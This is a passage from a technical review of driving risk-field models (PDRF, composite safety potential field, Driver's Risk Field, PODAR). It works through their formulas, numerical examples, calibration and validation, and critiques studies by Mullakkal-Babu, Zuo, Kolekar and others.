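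In the motorway scene of the earlier sections, the car in the next lane is 17 metres ahead, centre to centre, and 3.5 metres to the side, and the ego vehicle gains on it at 3 m/s. With τ = 3 seconds and cars 5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, the cars will overlap if the other one brakes at 0.7 to 2.9 m/s² and accelerates sideways towards the ego vehicle at 0.4 to 1.2 m/s². Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues use 0.7 m/s² lengthwise and 0.2 m/s² sideways as standard values for the acceleration noise. With these values, the probabilities that the two accelerations fall in those ranges are 0.17 and 0.03, which gives a collision probability of about 0.5 per cent. If both cars weigh 1,400 kg, the crash energy is 1,575 joules and the risk is 8 joules. Once the other car drifts towards the ego vehicle's lane at 1 m/s, the collision probability rises to 16 per cent and the risk to 275 joules. By comparison,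 the driving safety field had less than doubled by the time the same car was halfway across the line.

The risk term for roadside barriers is simpler. Its energy part uses only the ego vehicle's speed towards the barrier, scaled by a rigidity factor between 0 and 1. Its probability part falls exponentially from 1 at the barrier to about 0.001 at the centre of the lane. A 1,400 kg car drifting at 1 m/s towards a concrete wall with a rigidity of 0.61 has a risk of 13 joules halfway between the lane centre and the wall, and 427 joules at the wall.

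Because p refers to a single moment, the choice of τ can hide a collision. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a stationary car at 15 m/s with 20 metres between their centres. The cars touch after 1 second, but the model places the ego vehicle 25 metres beyond the other car after 3 seconds, as if it had driven through it, so p is practically zero with τ = 3. A smaller τ, or a calculation made earlier in the approach, would reveal the danger.

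Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues criticise TTC for failing when two vehicles travel at the same speed, but their own energy term is zero when the relative velocity is zero. Their model therefore assigns no risk to a car following 8 metres behind another at the same speed, however large p is.

### Near-crashes and simulated crashes

Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues first applied PDRF to three events from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded about 2 million miles of everyday driving in 100 instrumented cars. The recordings include 761 near-crashes but lack the sideways motion of the other vehicles, so the researchers picked events in which that motion did not matter. In one event, a driver drifted towards a concrete barrier. The risk started to rise 2 seconds into the recording and peaked at 3.2 seconds, when she steered back.

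The two remaining drivers avoided a rear-end collision, one by swerving and one by braking. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues compared four values of τ for these events. With τ = 1 second the risk never rose, and with τ = 4 seconds it could peak several times in a single event. With τ = 3 seconds it peaked once, close to when the driver began to react. They therefore kept this value for their simulations, although two events are little evidence for the choice.

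In the simulations, 49 of 676 cut-ins at different combinations of speed ended in a collision. PDRF flagged all 49 and none of the others, while a rule that flagged any TTC below 3 seconds missed 24. All 24 were sideswipes, which a TTC computed along the lane cannot detect. In another 1,217 runs, the car ahead braked at 5 m/s² until it stopped. Both measures flagged all 801 collisions, but PDRF gave 85 false alarms and TTC gave 98 (the published PDRF counts add up to three runs too few).

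PDRF raised a flag at any risk above zero joules, so these runs tested whether the model detects a possible collision. They did not test the size of its risk values or measure how early it raised the flag. The lengthwise acceleration noise was set to 0.4 m/s² for the cut-ins and 2 m/s² for the hard braking. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues warn that too large a value can cause false warnings in cut-ins and too small a value can miss crashes under hard braking. A system on the road would have to set the value before it could detect which scenario was coming.

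A multi-step version of PDRF compares planned paths. It allows the other vehicle 25 possible pairs of accelerations in each of four one-second steps, which makes 390,625 trajectories, and adds up the probabilities of those that lead to a collision. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues tested it on four plans for a car approaching the end of a lane. PDRF rated a lane change with braking at 2 m/s² as the riskiest plan, while a generalised TTC, which has no term for severity, rated a lane change with gentler braking as the riskiest. Both measures rated staying in lane as the safest.

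In *Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data*, Lu, He and colleagues (2021) later compared the single-step version with five other measures, after calibrating all six to the same criterion of risk. No measure did well on everything. PDRF was the most robust but took the longest to compute, and TTC was the fastest but did poorly on timeliness and robustness.

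### Nearness now

In *Composite Safety Potential Field for Highway Driving Risk Assessment*, Zuo, Bian and colleagues (2025) compute a subjective field from how near vehicles are now and a separate objective field from the prospect of a collision. They separate the two because most drivers would feel uneasy 8 metres behind another car at motorway speed, even if both cars were travelling at the same speed.

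The subjective field is a generalised Gaussian, a bell curve with an adjustable exponent:

$$r_s=\exp\left(-\left|\frac{\Delta x}{\gamma_x}\right|^{\beta_x}-\left|\frac{\Delta y}{\gamma_y}\right|^{\beta_y}\right)$$

The scales γ set how far the field reaches. If the other car is directly ahead at a distance of γ_x, the value is 1/e, or about 0.37, and Zuo and colleagues treat the contour at this value as the edge of the driver's safety space. The exponents β, which are at least 2, set how sharp that edge is. An exponent of 2 gives a bell curve, and larger ones give a flat top with steep sides. Zuo and colleagues measure Δx and Δy between the nearest points of the two vehicles. Lane lines and road edges have similar terms that depend only on sideways distance.

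To combine several vehicles, the model multiplies the values of 1 − r_s and subtracts the product from 1. Two cars with a risk of 0.5 each give a combined risk of 0.75, and the total can never exceed 1. The risks from many distant cars can still add up, but much less easily than in the driving safety field, because a Gaussian falls off so fast. Zuo and colleagues describe the same rule for the objective field, but their printed equation mistakenly has a sum instead of a product, which would give two cars with zero risk a combined risk of −1.

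### Time and distance of closest approach

The objective field starts from the assumption that both vehicles keep their present velocities. Let **D** = (Δx, Δy) be the other car's position relative to the ego vehicle and **V** = (Δv_x, Δv_y) its relative velocity. After t seconds the squared distance between them is

$$|\mathbf{D}+\mathbf{V}t|^2=|\mathbf{D}|^2+2t\,(\mathbf{D}\cdot\mathbf{V})+t^2|\mathbf{V}|^2$$

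This is a parabola in t, and its lowest point is where the derivative, 2(**D**·**V**) + 2t|**V**|², equals zero. The time of closest approach is therefore

$$t_m=-\frac{\mathbf{D}\cdot\mathbf{V}}{|\mathbf{V}|^2}=-\frac{\Delta x\,\Delta v_x+\Delta y\,\Delta v_y}{\Delta v_x^2+\Delta v_y^2}$$

Putting t_m back into the squared distance and taking the root gives the distance at that moment:

$$d_m=\frac{|\Delta y\,\Delta v_x-\Delta x\,\Delta v_y|}{\sqrt{\Delta v_x^2+\Delta v_y^2}}$$

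The distance depends on the direction of the relative velocity but not on its size. If both components of **V** double, the cars pass each other at the same distance in half the time. The objective field combines the two quantities:

$$r_o=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{d_m}{d^*}\right)^{\beta_p}\right]\exp\left[-\left(\frac{t_m}{t^*}\right)^{\beta_t}\right]$$

The value is high only if the cars will come close to each other soon. The scales d\* and t\* define "close" and "soon". Zuo and colleagues call the result a collision probability, but no one has checked it against how often collisions happen.

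Suppose a car cuts in from 15 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the side. The gap along the road closes at 5 m/s and the gap across it at 1 m/s, so **D** = (15, 3.5) and **V** = (−5, −1). Then

$$t_m=\frac{75+3.5}{26}\approx3.0\text{ s},\qquad d_m=\frac{|-17.5+15|}{\sqrt{26}}\approx0.49\text{ m}$$

Suppose the subjective scales are 10 metres along the road and 2 metres across it, d\* is 2 metres, t\* is 3 seconds, and all exponents are 2. If the cars are treated as points, so that both fields use the same distances, the subjective value is exp(−2.25 − 3.06), or about 0.005. The objective value is exp(−0.06) × exp(−1.01), or about 0.34.

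| Situation | Time of closest approach | Subjective value | Objective value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in from 15 m ahead and 3.5 m to the side | 3.0 s | 0.005 | 0.34 |
| Ego vehicle 8 m behind, equal speeds | Undefined | 0.53 | 0 |
| Same position as the cut-in, velocities reversed | −3.0 s | 0.005 | 0 |

Steady following shows the opposite pattern to the cut-in. The subjective value is exp(−0.64), or 0.53, but the time of closest approach is undefined (zero divided by zero) because the distance between the vehicles never changes.

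### Vehicles that move apart

In the last row of the table, the other car is at the same place but pulling away at 5 m/s lengthwise and 1 m/s sideways. The formulas again give a distance of 0.49 metres, but the time is −3.0 seconds, which means the closest approach along these lines of motion was 3 seconds ago. An exponent of 2 removes the minus sign, so the departing car gets the same 0.34 as the one cutting in. An exponent of 3 would be worse, because it would make the time factor about 2.8, although the factor should never exceed 1. With a fractional exponent such as 2.5, the result is not a real number, and a computer program would return an error.

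Zuo and colleagues prevent this by applying the formula only if **D**·**V** is negative, which means that the distance is shrinking. Otherwise, including when the velocities are equal, the objective value is zero. Replacing a negative time with zero fails unless the program also replaces d_m with the present distance. Without that second replacement, the departing car in the example would get a value of 0.94.

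*STRAP* (Ning, Bian and colleagues, 2025) and *From Cues to Horizons* (Ning, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reuse the composite field for trajectory prediction. Both print the objective formula without this condition, though their software may well apply it.

### Steering, braking and the length of a car

Constant velocity is a reasonable assumption for a second or so, but danger on a motorway often begins with a change of velocity. If the car 8 metres ahead brakes at 5 m/s² and the ego driver does not react, the cars touch after 1.8 seconds. When the braking starts, the relative velocity is still zero, and so is the objective value. The subjective field covers this case by assigning risk to the short gap. It captures less of the risk from a car in the next lane whose driver has signalled and is about to change lanes, because that car is neither very near nor on a converging course.

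The assumption can also exaggerate danger. A car moving sideways at 1 m/s during a lane change will normally straighten out in its new lane, but the calculation assumes it will keep moving across the road. PDRF allows for such changes by the other driver through its distribution of accelerations, but it does not allow for changes by the ego driver. A neural forecast of the motion can replace the assumption, but the forecast's errors then affect the risk value.

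Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that the distance term ignores the length of the vehicles. In the cut-in example, if distances are measured between centres, cars 5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide touch after 2.0 seconds, one second before their centres are closest. In the slower cut-in of the motorway scene, the ego vehicle gains at 3 m/s while the other car drifts across at 1 m/s. If neither car changes its velocity, their bodies collide after 4.0 seconds. Their centres would be closest only after 5.5 seconds, at a distance of 2.1 metres, because the other car would by then have drifted out on the far side. With the settings that Zuo and colleagues use, the objective value is only about 0.01, even though the cars are on a collision course. PDRF avoids this error by testing whether the two cars' rectangles overlap.

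Those settings are partly a matter of choice. Zuo and colleagues set d\* to half the combined width of the two vehicles, with an exponent of 10, so the distance term falls sharply near d\*. For two cars 1.8 metres wide, it falls from 0.85 at 1.5 metres to 0.01 at 2.1 metres. They set t\* to 7.5 seconds, about the 5th percentile of the positive TTC values in the highD recordings, with an exponent of 2. The first cut-in then scores 0.85 instead of 0.34.

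### Calibration from the gaps that drivers keep

Zuo and colleagues calibrated the subjective field on highD, using a method that Jiao and colleagues had developed for urban traffic. The method assumes that drivers tolerate the spacings they often keep and feel threatened by rare ones. It treats 1 − r_s as the likelihood of finding another vehicle at a given spacing and chooses the exponents that make the recorded spacings most likely. This criterion can't set the scales, because a field that was zero everywhere would score best. The method instead sets them using the distance at which the likelihood begins to change rapidly.

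They fitted each whole-number speed separately, averaged over 20 random samples of vehicles, and drew a smooth curve through the results. The lengthwise scale grows from 10.6 metres at 15 m/s to 13.6 metres at 30 m/s. The sideways scale stays near 1.43 metres, with an exponent of 5. With these values, the subjective field rises from about 0.05 to 0.49 when the third car of the motorway scene moves from the next lane to 12 metres in front of the ego vehicle.

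At 30 m/s, a scale of 13.6 metres is less than half a second of travel. The calibration therefore marks the gap that few German drivers go below, which may be much shorter than the gap at which they begin to feel uneasy. The drivers were not asked when they felt uneasy. Traffic law, lane width and traffic density also affect which spacings are rare. In *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make a related objection to measures that derive risk from unusual spacing, which is that unusual situations can be safe and common ones can be dangerous.

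### What drivers did next

Zuo and colleagues also tested the composite field on highD. Drivers braked harder in the second after the objective value for the car ahead passed a threshold, and the higher the threshold, the harder they braked. When a vehicle in a neighbouring lane produced a high objective value, drivers who were not changing lanes tended to accelerate sideways, away from it. They also tended to drift away from a side after the subjective value there had been high.

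These results show that both fields are related to behaviour in the expected direction. The braking result is a weak test, though, because a driver closing in on a slower car eventually has to brake, and TTC would show much the same pattern. Zuo and colleagues did not report how often the field was high when drivers did nothing.

Three cases illustrate what each part contributes. In stop-and-go traffic, the objective field mostly followed the inverse of TTC. In an abandoned lane change, the objective field and a two-dimensional TTC both registered the danger as the driver began to move over, while Wang and colleagues' relative index rose only about 6 seconds later, when the cars were side by side. In the third case, the ego driver moved to the far side of the lane while overtaking a car that had strayed towards the line. Neither TTC nor the objective field registered any danger, because the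 cars were not on a collision course, but the subjective field peaked before the driver moved. Only the subjective field thus added something to a good two-dimensional TTC. The comparison with the relative index was uneven, because Zuo and colleagues had fitted their subjective field to these recordings but ran the index with its original hand-set coefficients.

### Tests against real crashes

None of these tests of the composite field included a crash. Zuo and colleagues present independence from rare crash data as an advantage. This is true for calibration, but it also leaves unknown how well the objective value separates encounters that end in a collision from those that do not. The evidence for PDRF is a little stronger because it includes three real near-crashes and simulated collisions. In *From Cues to Horizons*, Ning and colleagues used crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2, but only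 to score predicted paths, not the field itself.

Li and colleagues tested risk measures against real events, using 180 sequences from the 100-Car study that led to a crash or near-crash and 129 safe ones. A measure raises an alarm the first time it passes a threshold. They scored each measure on how many dangerous sequences it caught, how many of its alarms were right and how early the alarms came. Their own model is a neural network trained on pairs of moments in which one is presumably riskier than the other, such as a later and an earlier moment of the same conflict.

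When each measure had to catch at least 90 per cent of the dangerous sequences, 99.4 per cent of the network's alarms were correct, compared with 97 to 98 per cent for three of the established measures and 65 per cent for a two-dimensional TTC. The TTC result was little better than the 58 per cent that would come from raising an alarm in every sequence. When at least 90 per cent of alarms had to be correct, the network's warnings came on average 4.3 seconds before the crash or critical moment, compared with 2.9 to 3.5 seconds for the four established measures. The network also outperformed the established measures on SHRP2 crashes, which Li and colleagues had left out of the training.

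All these rates would be lower on the road, because dangerous moments are a tiny fraction of ordinary driving but made up more than half of the test data. Li and colleagues also removed hard braking from the safe sequences, which made them easier to tell apart from the dangerous ones. But they tested every measure on the same events. A risk field could be tested the same way, using its value at the ego vehicle's position as the score, though Li and colleagues did not include one among their baselines.

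## The driver's risk field: danger laid ahead of the car

Unlike the earlier fields, the Driver's Risk Field (DRF) belongs to the driver and extends ahead of the ego vehicle. Other vehicles, trees and grass verges are assigned costs but have no fields of their own.

In Näätänen and Summala's terms, the field is the subjective probability of an event and the cost is its consequence. Researchers can therefore measure the field separately by using identical obstacles and changing only where they appear.

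### The 77-obstacle experiment

Kolekar and colleagues did this in a driving simulator in Delft. Eight people with an average age of 25 drove at a constant 25 m/s along a straight, empty road 7 metres wide. On each trial, a low block 25 centimetres wide and 15 metres long appeared at one of 77 positions, which combined seven distances, from 25 to 175 metres ahead, with eleven sideways offsets of up to 2.05 metres from the middle of the road. Each position came up four times in random order, so each person faced 308 obstacles. The car was 1.8 metres wide and would have hit only the obstacles in the centre row, but the drivers did not know this.

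Each trial produced two measurements. The first was a number the driver called out as soon as the block appeared, for how much steering seemed necessary at that instant. There was no fixed scale, and zero meant no steering was needed yet. The other was the largest steering angle in the first second, with anything under 2 degrees counted as zero.

Both responses shrank as the obstacle moved sideways, roughly along a Gaussian curve, and as it moved further ahead, roughly along a power law. All eight drivers responded to obstacles that the car would have missed, so the field is wider than the car. The spoken numbers and the steering angles correlated at 0.86 on average. That may overstate the agreement, because the drivers gave both responses on the same trial and one could influence the other. Drivers also did not always steer when they reported a need to. At 30 of the 77 positions, one driver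 reported a need to steer but did not turn the wheel within a second.

For most drivers, the field had the shape of an hourglass, wide at both ends. Kolekar and colleagues had expected it to widen steadily with distance, because small errors in perception and steering add up. They suggest that the field is wide near the car because drivers are startled. A driver who sees a block appear one second ahead may jerk the wheel before working out exactly where it is.

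The experiment measured steering, so treating the result as perceived risk assumes that people steer in proportion to the risk they feel. The experiment also used only one speed.

### Arc, ridge, height and width

In their driver model, Kolekar and colleagues turned the measured shape into formulas that change with the car's speed and steering. The model first predicts the car's path, assuming that the driver holds the steering angle constant. A car with wheelbase L and its front wheels at an angle δ follows a circle of radius

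$$R_{car}=\frac{L}{\tan\delta}$$

With a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and an angle of 2 degrees, the radius is 77 metres. The field is a ridge along this arc with a Gaussian cross-section:

$$z(x,y)=a(s)\,\exp\left(-\frac{\left(\sqrt{(x-x_c)^2+(y-y_c)^2}-R_{car}\right)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The point (x_c, y_c) is the centre of the circle, so the large bracket is the distance of the point (x, y) from the arc. On a straight road, it is simply the sideways distance from the car's path. The height a and the width σ depend on s, the distance along the arc:

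$$a(s)=p\,(s-v\,t_{la})^2,\qquad \sigma_i=(m+k_i|\delta|)\,s+c$$

Here v is the ego vehicle's speed and t_la is the look-ahead time. The height is greatest at the car and falls to zero at a distance of v·t_la. The field has to end there because the parabola would rise again beyond it. The constant p sets how high and steep the ridge is.

The width starts at c, which is meant to be a quarter of the car's width, and grows with distance at a rate m. Steering widens the ridge further, by k₁ on the inside of the bend and k₂ on the outside. If k₂ is larger, the field spreads further over the outer edge of the road than the inner edge, so the modelled car moves inwards and cuts the corner.

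These formulas simplify the measurements by replacing the power law with a parabola and the hourglass with a steady widening. Kolekar and colleagues left out the widening near the car because it mattered only for obstacles that appeared suddenly or came from behind, and the driver in the model sees objects in advance. The changes with speed and steering are based on other research rather than the 77-obstacle data. That research suggests that drivers look a constant time ahead and steer less precisely at larger angles.

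### One square of the grid

To get a single risk value, the model divides the road into a grid, multiplies the field in each square by the cost of whatever is there, and adds up the products:

$$C=\sum_{\text{grid}}\text{cost}(x,y)\cdot z(x,y)$$

One square is enough to show the arithmetic. The parameters come from a later test-track study by Kolekar, Petermeijer and colleagues (2021), *A risk field-based metric correlates with driver's perceived risk*: p = 0.04, t_la = 3 seconds, m = 0.0055 and c = 0.75. At 15 m/s on a straight road, the field reaches 45 metres ahead. For a square 22.5 metres ahead and 2 metres to the side,

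$$a=0.04\,(22.5-45)^2=20.25,\qquad \sigma=0.0055\times22.5+0.75\approx0.874$$

$$z=20.25\,\exp\left(-\frac{2^2}{2\times0.874^2}\right)\approx1.47$$

A parked car has a cost of 5,000, so it adds about 7,400 to the total if it covers this square. Ground beside the road, with a cost of 500, would add about 740. If the parked car were directly in the ego vehicle's path at the same distance, each square it covered would add about 101,000.

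The unit of these numbers is arbitrary. The field represents a probability, but its height at the car is 81 in this example, and its values do not add up to one. The total also depends on the grid, because halving the sides of the squares quadruples their number. With the original driver model's parameters and costs, the same square adds about 9.5 instead of 7,400. Totals can therefore be compared only if they use the same parameters, costs and grid.

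Values to the side of the path depend heavily on c. The quarter-width rule gives the published value of 0.75 only for a car 3 metres wide. For a car 1.8 metres wide, it gives c = 0.45, and the square's contribution drops from 7,400 to about 230.

Doubling the ego vehicle's speed from 15 to 30 m/s makes the field in the example square nine times as high, at 13.3. Over a long strip of equal cost, such as a verge, the total grows roughly with the cube of the speed, so slowing down by 10 per cent removes about 27 per cent of the risk. The formula does not include the speed of other vehicles, so a car 20 metres ahead adds the same amount whether it is braking or pulling away, until the distance changes.

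### A driver who acts only above a threshold

Kolekar and colleagues combined the field with a simple controller with a desired speed and a risk threshold. While the risk is below the threshold, the controller brings the car towards the desired speed and keeps it pointing along the road. When the risk exceeds the threshold, the controller searches for a steering angle that would bring the risk back below the threshold. If one exists and the car is still below its desired speed, the controller steers just enough to bring the risk down to the threshold and continues to accelerate. If none exists, it chooses the angle with the lowest risk and brakes.

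Because the model steers "just enough", the car can wander within its lane, as real drivers do. With a threshold alone, the car would drift from one side of the lane to the other and correct only at the limits. The rule that prevents this is unrelated to risk and keeps the car pointing along the road.

The parameters of the driver model come from one volunteer, a 25-year-old man who drove a simulated track ten times normally and ten times after being told to drive faster. Kolekar and colleagues fitted the field and the cost assigned to a car to the normal laps. For the fast laps they kept these values and changed only the threshold (from 3,000 to 5,200), the desired speed (from 21.6 to 26.0 m/s) and the strength of acceleration. In this model, the man perceives the same risk when driving faster but tolerates more of it. That may not explain differences between people, since the size of the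 field varied from driver to driver in the 77-obstacle experiment.

### Seven scenarios

Kolekar and colleagues then ran the model through seven scenarios and compared its behaviour with published studies of human drivers.

| Scenario | Behaviour of the model | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Bends | Cuts corners less and drives faster as the radius grows | 4 drivers on Chinese mountain roads; 8,400 cars on 35 American bends |
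| Lane width | Wanders more and drives faster in wider lanes | Two simulator studies with 28 and 24 drivers |
| Car parked partly in the lane | Moves away and slows down | Simulator study with 29 drivers |
| Cars parked beside the lane | Moves away from a row on one side; slows down more for rows on both sides | Simulator game with 12 players, with water and grass beside the road |
| Following a car | Keeps a nearly constant time gap; brakes harder when approaching faster | 184,546 pairs of vehicles on Chinese highways; 12 drivers braking for a foam car |
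| Overtaking | Needs more distance and starts at a higher TTC when the other car is faster | 8 drivers on an airfield; 45 drivers from the 100-Car study |
| Oncoming traffic | Moves away and slows down | 6,599 vehicles on a Finnish bend |

The model matched the direction of every effect except that of oncoming traffic on speed. Drivers' speed did not change significantly on the Finnish bend, although another road study found that drivers slowed down. The model also kept longer time gaps than the average human driver. After overtaking, it did not return fully to its own lane, because the empty overtaking lane had almost no cost and the risk was already below the threshold.

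Matching the direction of an effect is a modest test. Car-following gaps and overtaking were each simulated at only two speeds of the other car, so a model that responded at random would be right about half the time. Some of the behaviour also follows directly from the formulas. Kolekar and colleagues acknowledge that the model cuts corners only because the field is wider on the outside of the bend, and that it would take every bend at the same speed if the field did not widen with steering. The simulator game is a weak comparison for speed, because the car's position on the road determined its speed and players could not choose to slow down.

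Covering this range of scenarios with one set of field parameters is still impressive, since most driver models cover a single task. But the model does not account for risks that have no physical object. At a junction, it would speed up because there is more open road, whereas a human driver would slow down in case another car appeared.

### Predicting motion without a neural network

A behaviour model can predict motion if it runs forward from a driver's present position. Jensen, Luster and colleagues, in *Mathematical Models of Human Drivers Using Artificial Risk Fields*, used a field in this way, but made the driver's choices random. Their model, developed at the University of Colorado Boulder and Purdue University, considers 21 accelerations and 21 turning rates. For each combination, it computes where the car would be after a short preview time, and it assigns the probability

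$$P(u\mid x)\propto\exp\left(-\text{risk}(x')-\text{cost}(u)\right)$$

Here x is the present state, u is the action and x′ is the state at the end of the preview time. An action whose combined risk and cost is lower by 2 is 7.4 times as likely. The cost rises with the square of the acceleration and of the turning rate, because drivers prefer gentle control. The risk is

$$\text{risk}=A\,d_{line}^2+B\,\exp\left(-\frac{d_{obs}^2}{d_o^2}\right)+C\,(v-v_{target})^2$$

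d_line is the distance from the car to the centre line of the course, d_obs is the distance to the next obstacle, and d_o is the obstacle's diameter, 0.3 metres. The model has five weights, three for the risk (A, B and C) and two for the cost. For a fixed preview time, the log-likelihood is a concave function of these weights, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. A standard solver can therefore find the best fit, which is not guaranteed when training a neural network.

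Six students drove a simulated 4.8-kilometre course at night with four tyres in their lane, steering with their weaker hand. Jensen and colleagues fitted the weights to each driver's first two encounters with a tyre and predicted the path around the other two. Their prediction for each moment was the median position across 100 simulated runs. Over 17 drives without a collision, the predicted point was typically 0.49 metres from the driver's path after 5 seconds, 1.11 metres after 10 seconds and 0.76 metres after 20 seconds. The largest deviation at 20 seconds was 1.48 metres.

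These errors are much smaller than those of typical trajectory predictors, but they measure something easier. Jensen and colleagues measured the distance to the line that the driver followed, not to the driver's position at the same moment, so being too far ahead or behind did not count as an error. The predicted speed was wrong by 2.5 m/s on average after 20 seconds. If the speed error grew steadily from zero to that value in one direction, the car would end up 25 metres from its predicted position. Jensen and colleagues also did not compare their predictions with a simple rule such as following the middle of the lane. A car 1.8 metres wide that stays within a lane 3 metres wide is never more than 0.6 metres from the middle, so such a rule might have done well except around the tyres.

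The fitted weights show two further weaknesses in the model. The median weight for keeping to the target speed was zero, so the model explained almost nothing about how drivers chose their speed. The obstacle term is very narrow, so it does little to keep the whole car clear. With the median weight, it is 6.0 at a distance of 0.3 metres but only 0.002 at 0.9 metres, where the side of a typical car would touch the centre of the tyre. The preview time is also uncertain, because 1.2 seconds fitted best in 95 per cent of cases but was the longest value tested.

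At a junction without traffic lights, the main uncertainty is often which driver will go first. *Trajectory prediction of human-driven vehicles on the basis of risk field theory* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a risk-field model of driver behaviour to generate several hypotheses about how a driver plans to deal with the other vehicles. Each hypothesis has its own extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the vehicle's next position and speed, compares them with the new measurement and corrects its estimate. An interacting multiple model runs these filters in parallel and gives more weight to the hypotheses whose filters predict the measurements better.

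If "yield" and "go first" start with equal weights and each new measurement is four times as likely under "yield", the weight of "yield" rises to 0.80 after one measurement and 0.94 after two. This calculation ignores the chance that the driver changes plans. The combined forecast can still mislead while the weights are close, because averaging the positions of a car that stops and a car that drives on puts the car halfway across the junction.

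The Beihang University model also estimates how much risk the driver accepts, which plays much the same role as Kolekar and colleagues' threshold. Wang and colleagues report that combining the hypotheses makes the predictions more accurate. The advantage over neural predictors is that an engineer can see which plan the model predicts and its estimate of the risk the driver accepts.

### Extending the field behind the car

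The original DRF covers only the road ahead. Kolekar and colleagues suggested a field on all four sides but did not investigate its shape. *SafeDrive* (2024) supplies risk values from all directions to a large language model, which then chooses a manoeuvre. The K-Risk dataset, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *A knowledge-augmented dataset of high-risk driving scenarios with LLM annotations*, uses the same 360-degree version:

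$$C_{total}=\sum_{\text{grid}}\alpha_{front}\,z_{ego}+\sum_{\text{grid}}\alpha_{ego}\,z_{rear}$$

The first sum, as before, multiplies the ego vehicle's field by the costs α of the road users ahead. The second takes the forward field of each vehicle behind and multiplies it by the ego vehicle's cost, so a fast lorry close behind produces a high value. This neatly covers the rear without a new field shape, but it changes what the total means, because the second sum represents where the drivers behind may soon be, and the ego driver may not have noticed them.

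The Gaussian that Huang and colleagues print omits the square root in the original formula, so it subtracts the squared radius from the squared distance. This makes the ridge far too narrow. On an arc with a radius of 100 metres, the risk would fall as much at 1 centimetre from the path as it should at 2 metres. This may be only a printing error, and the software could use the correct formula.

K-Risk contains 31,398 events from 20 collections of driving data, including highD and part of NGSIM. Huang and colleagues first keep the 10 per cent of moments with the highest DRF values in each collection. They then look for hard braking, hard acceleration or abrupt lane changes that coincide with a low TTC or a predicted conflict. The 1,036 extreme events have a TTC below 2 seconds or predicted paths that overlap within 2 seconds.

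The DRF serves as a rough first filter, and TTC and predicted paths then determine which events count as extreme. Because the cut-off is relative, a tenth of the moments pass the first filter even in a dataset of very safe driving. Huang and colleagues do not report how many near-collisions the filter discards, so readers cannot judge whether it works.

Huang and colleagues also tested a language model on 262 extreme scenarios in a simulator. The model received a description of each scene with risk warnings and chose whether to keep its course, change lanes, accelerate or brake. The original human drivers had 14 collisions, while the model had 12 in its first trial, 7 in its second and 5 in its third. Between trials, however, the model received feedback on the cases it had failed, so the improvement partly reflects repeated attempts at the same scenes. The first trial, with two fewer collisions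 than the human drivers, is the fairer comparison. They did not run the test without the risk information, so it does not show what the field contributed.

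## Feeding risk values into a sequence model

A sequence model can take risk values directly as numbers, whereas Huang and colleagues gave their language model its risk information in words. For each past moment, a program computes the risk around a vehicle and adds a few of the resulting values to the vehicle's motion data. The network learns from both.

Han, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Risk Analysis and Safe Trajectory Planning for Intelligent and Connected Vehicles*, use this method in its plainest form. Their LSTM receives 11 numbers for every frame of a vehicle's history:

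$$X_i=(x_i,\;y_i,\;r_{i,1},\dots,r_{i,9})$$

The first two numbers for each frame are the vehicle's position, and the other nine are the risks that surrounding objects create at nine places around it. The history covers 30 frames, or three seconds, so the network predicts the vehicle's path from 330 numbers.

This format is practical because its length is fixed. A plain LSTM needs the same number of inputs at every step, but a vehicle may have two neighbours at one moment and fifteen a little later. Risk values also combine gaps, speeds and directions, which a small network would otherwise have to learn to combine from limited data. However, the network doesn't receive the details behind each value, so it can't distinguish a high risk on the left caused by one lorry from one caused by a queue of cars.

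### How PODAR computes a risk value

*Research on a Driver's Perceived Risk Prediction Model Considering Traffic Scene Interaction* (Yang, Huang and Hu, 2025) uses risk values to predict perceived risk. The values come from the potential damage risk model (PODAR), which Chen, Lan and colleagues developed at Tsinghua University (*PODAR*, 2022).

PODAR first predicts the paths of the ego vehicle and another road user over the next three seconds. At each time step, it assumes that the two collide with the velocities they would have at that moment, and it computes the damage as

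$$G=\tfrac{1}{2}(M_{ego}+M)\,V|V|,\qquad V=0.7\,v_c+0.3\,(v_{ego}+v)$$

Here v_ego and v are the two speeds, and v_c is the speed at which the road users approach each other along the line between them. The virtual mass M is the real mass in tonnes multiplied by a sensitivity of 1 for cars and lorries and 50 for cyclists and pedestrians. Unlike the virtual mass in the driving safety field, it does not depend on speed. A car therefore has a virtual mass of 1.8, a pedestrian 3.5, and a lorry or a bicycle 4.5.

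The model then reduces the damage according to how far in the future the moment is and how far apart the two bodies would be:

$$\text{risk}=G\,e^{-At}\,e^{-Bd}$$

The final PODAR value is the highest risk over all time steps and all road users. Chen and colleagues take the maximum because drivers attend to only a few objects at a time.

Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 15 m/s and is 20 metres behind a car travelling at 5 m/s. The closing speed is 10 m/s, so V is 7 + 6 = 13 m/s and the damage is 304. The cars would touch after 2 seconds. With A = 0.8 per second, the time factor at that moment is 0.20, and the risk is 61. A pedestrian standing 21.4 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10.7 m/s produces the same risk. The first driver could follow the slower car, while the second has to stop or steer around the pedestrian. A network that receives only the PODAR value cannot distinguish the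 two situations.

On a motorway, the damage term depends little on whether a gap is opening or closing. For an ego vehicle at 30 m/s, the damage from a car directly ahead is only about 30 per cent higher if that car travels at 27 m/s than at 33 m/s, because the sum of the two speeds dominates V. Most of the difference in risk between the two cases must therefore come from the predicted distances.

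The decay constants therefore matter a lot. Chen, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Individual Differences of Driver' Risk Perception*, fitted them and a scale for the damage to data from each of the eight drivers in Kolekar and colleagues' 77-obstacle experiment. They chose each driver's forecast horizon by inspecting the data. With these four parameters per driver, the model explained on average 93 per cent of the variance in the steering responses and 88 per cent in the spoken numbers. Kolekar and colleagues' separate curves used 47 parameters per driver.

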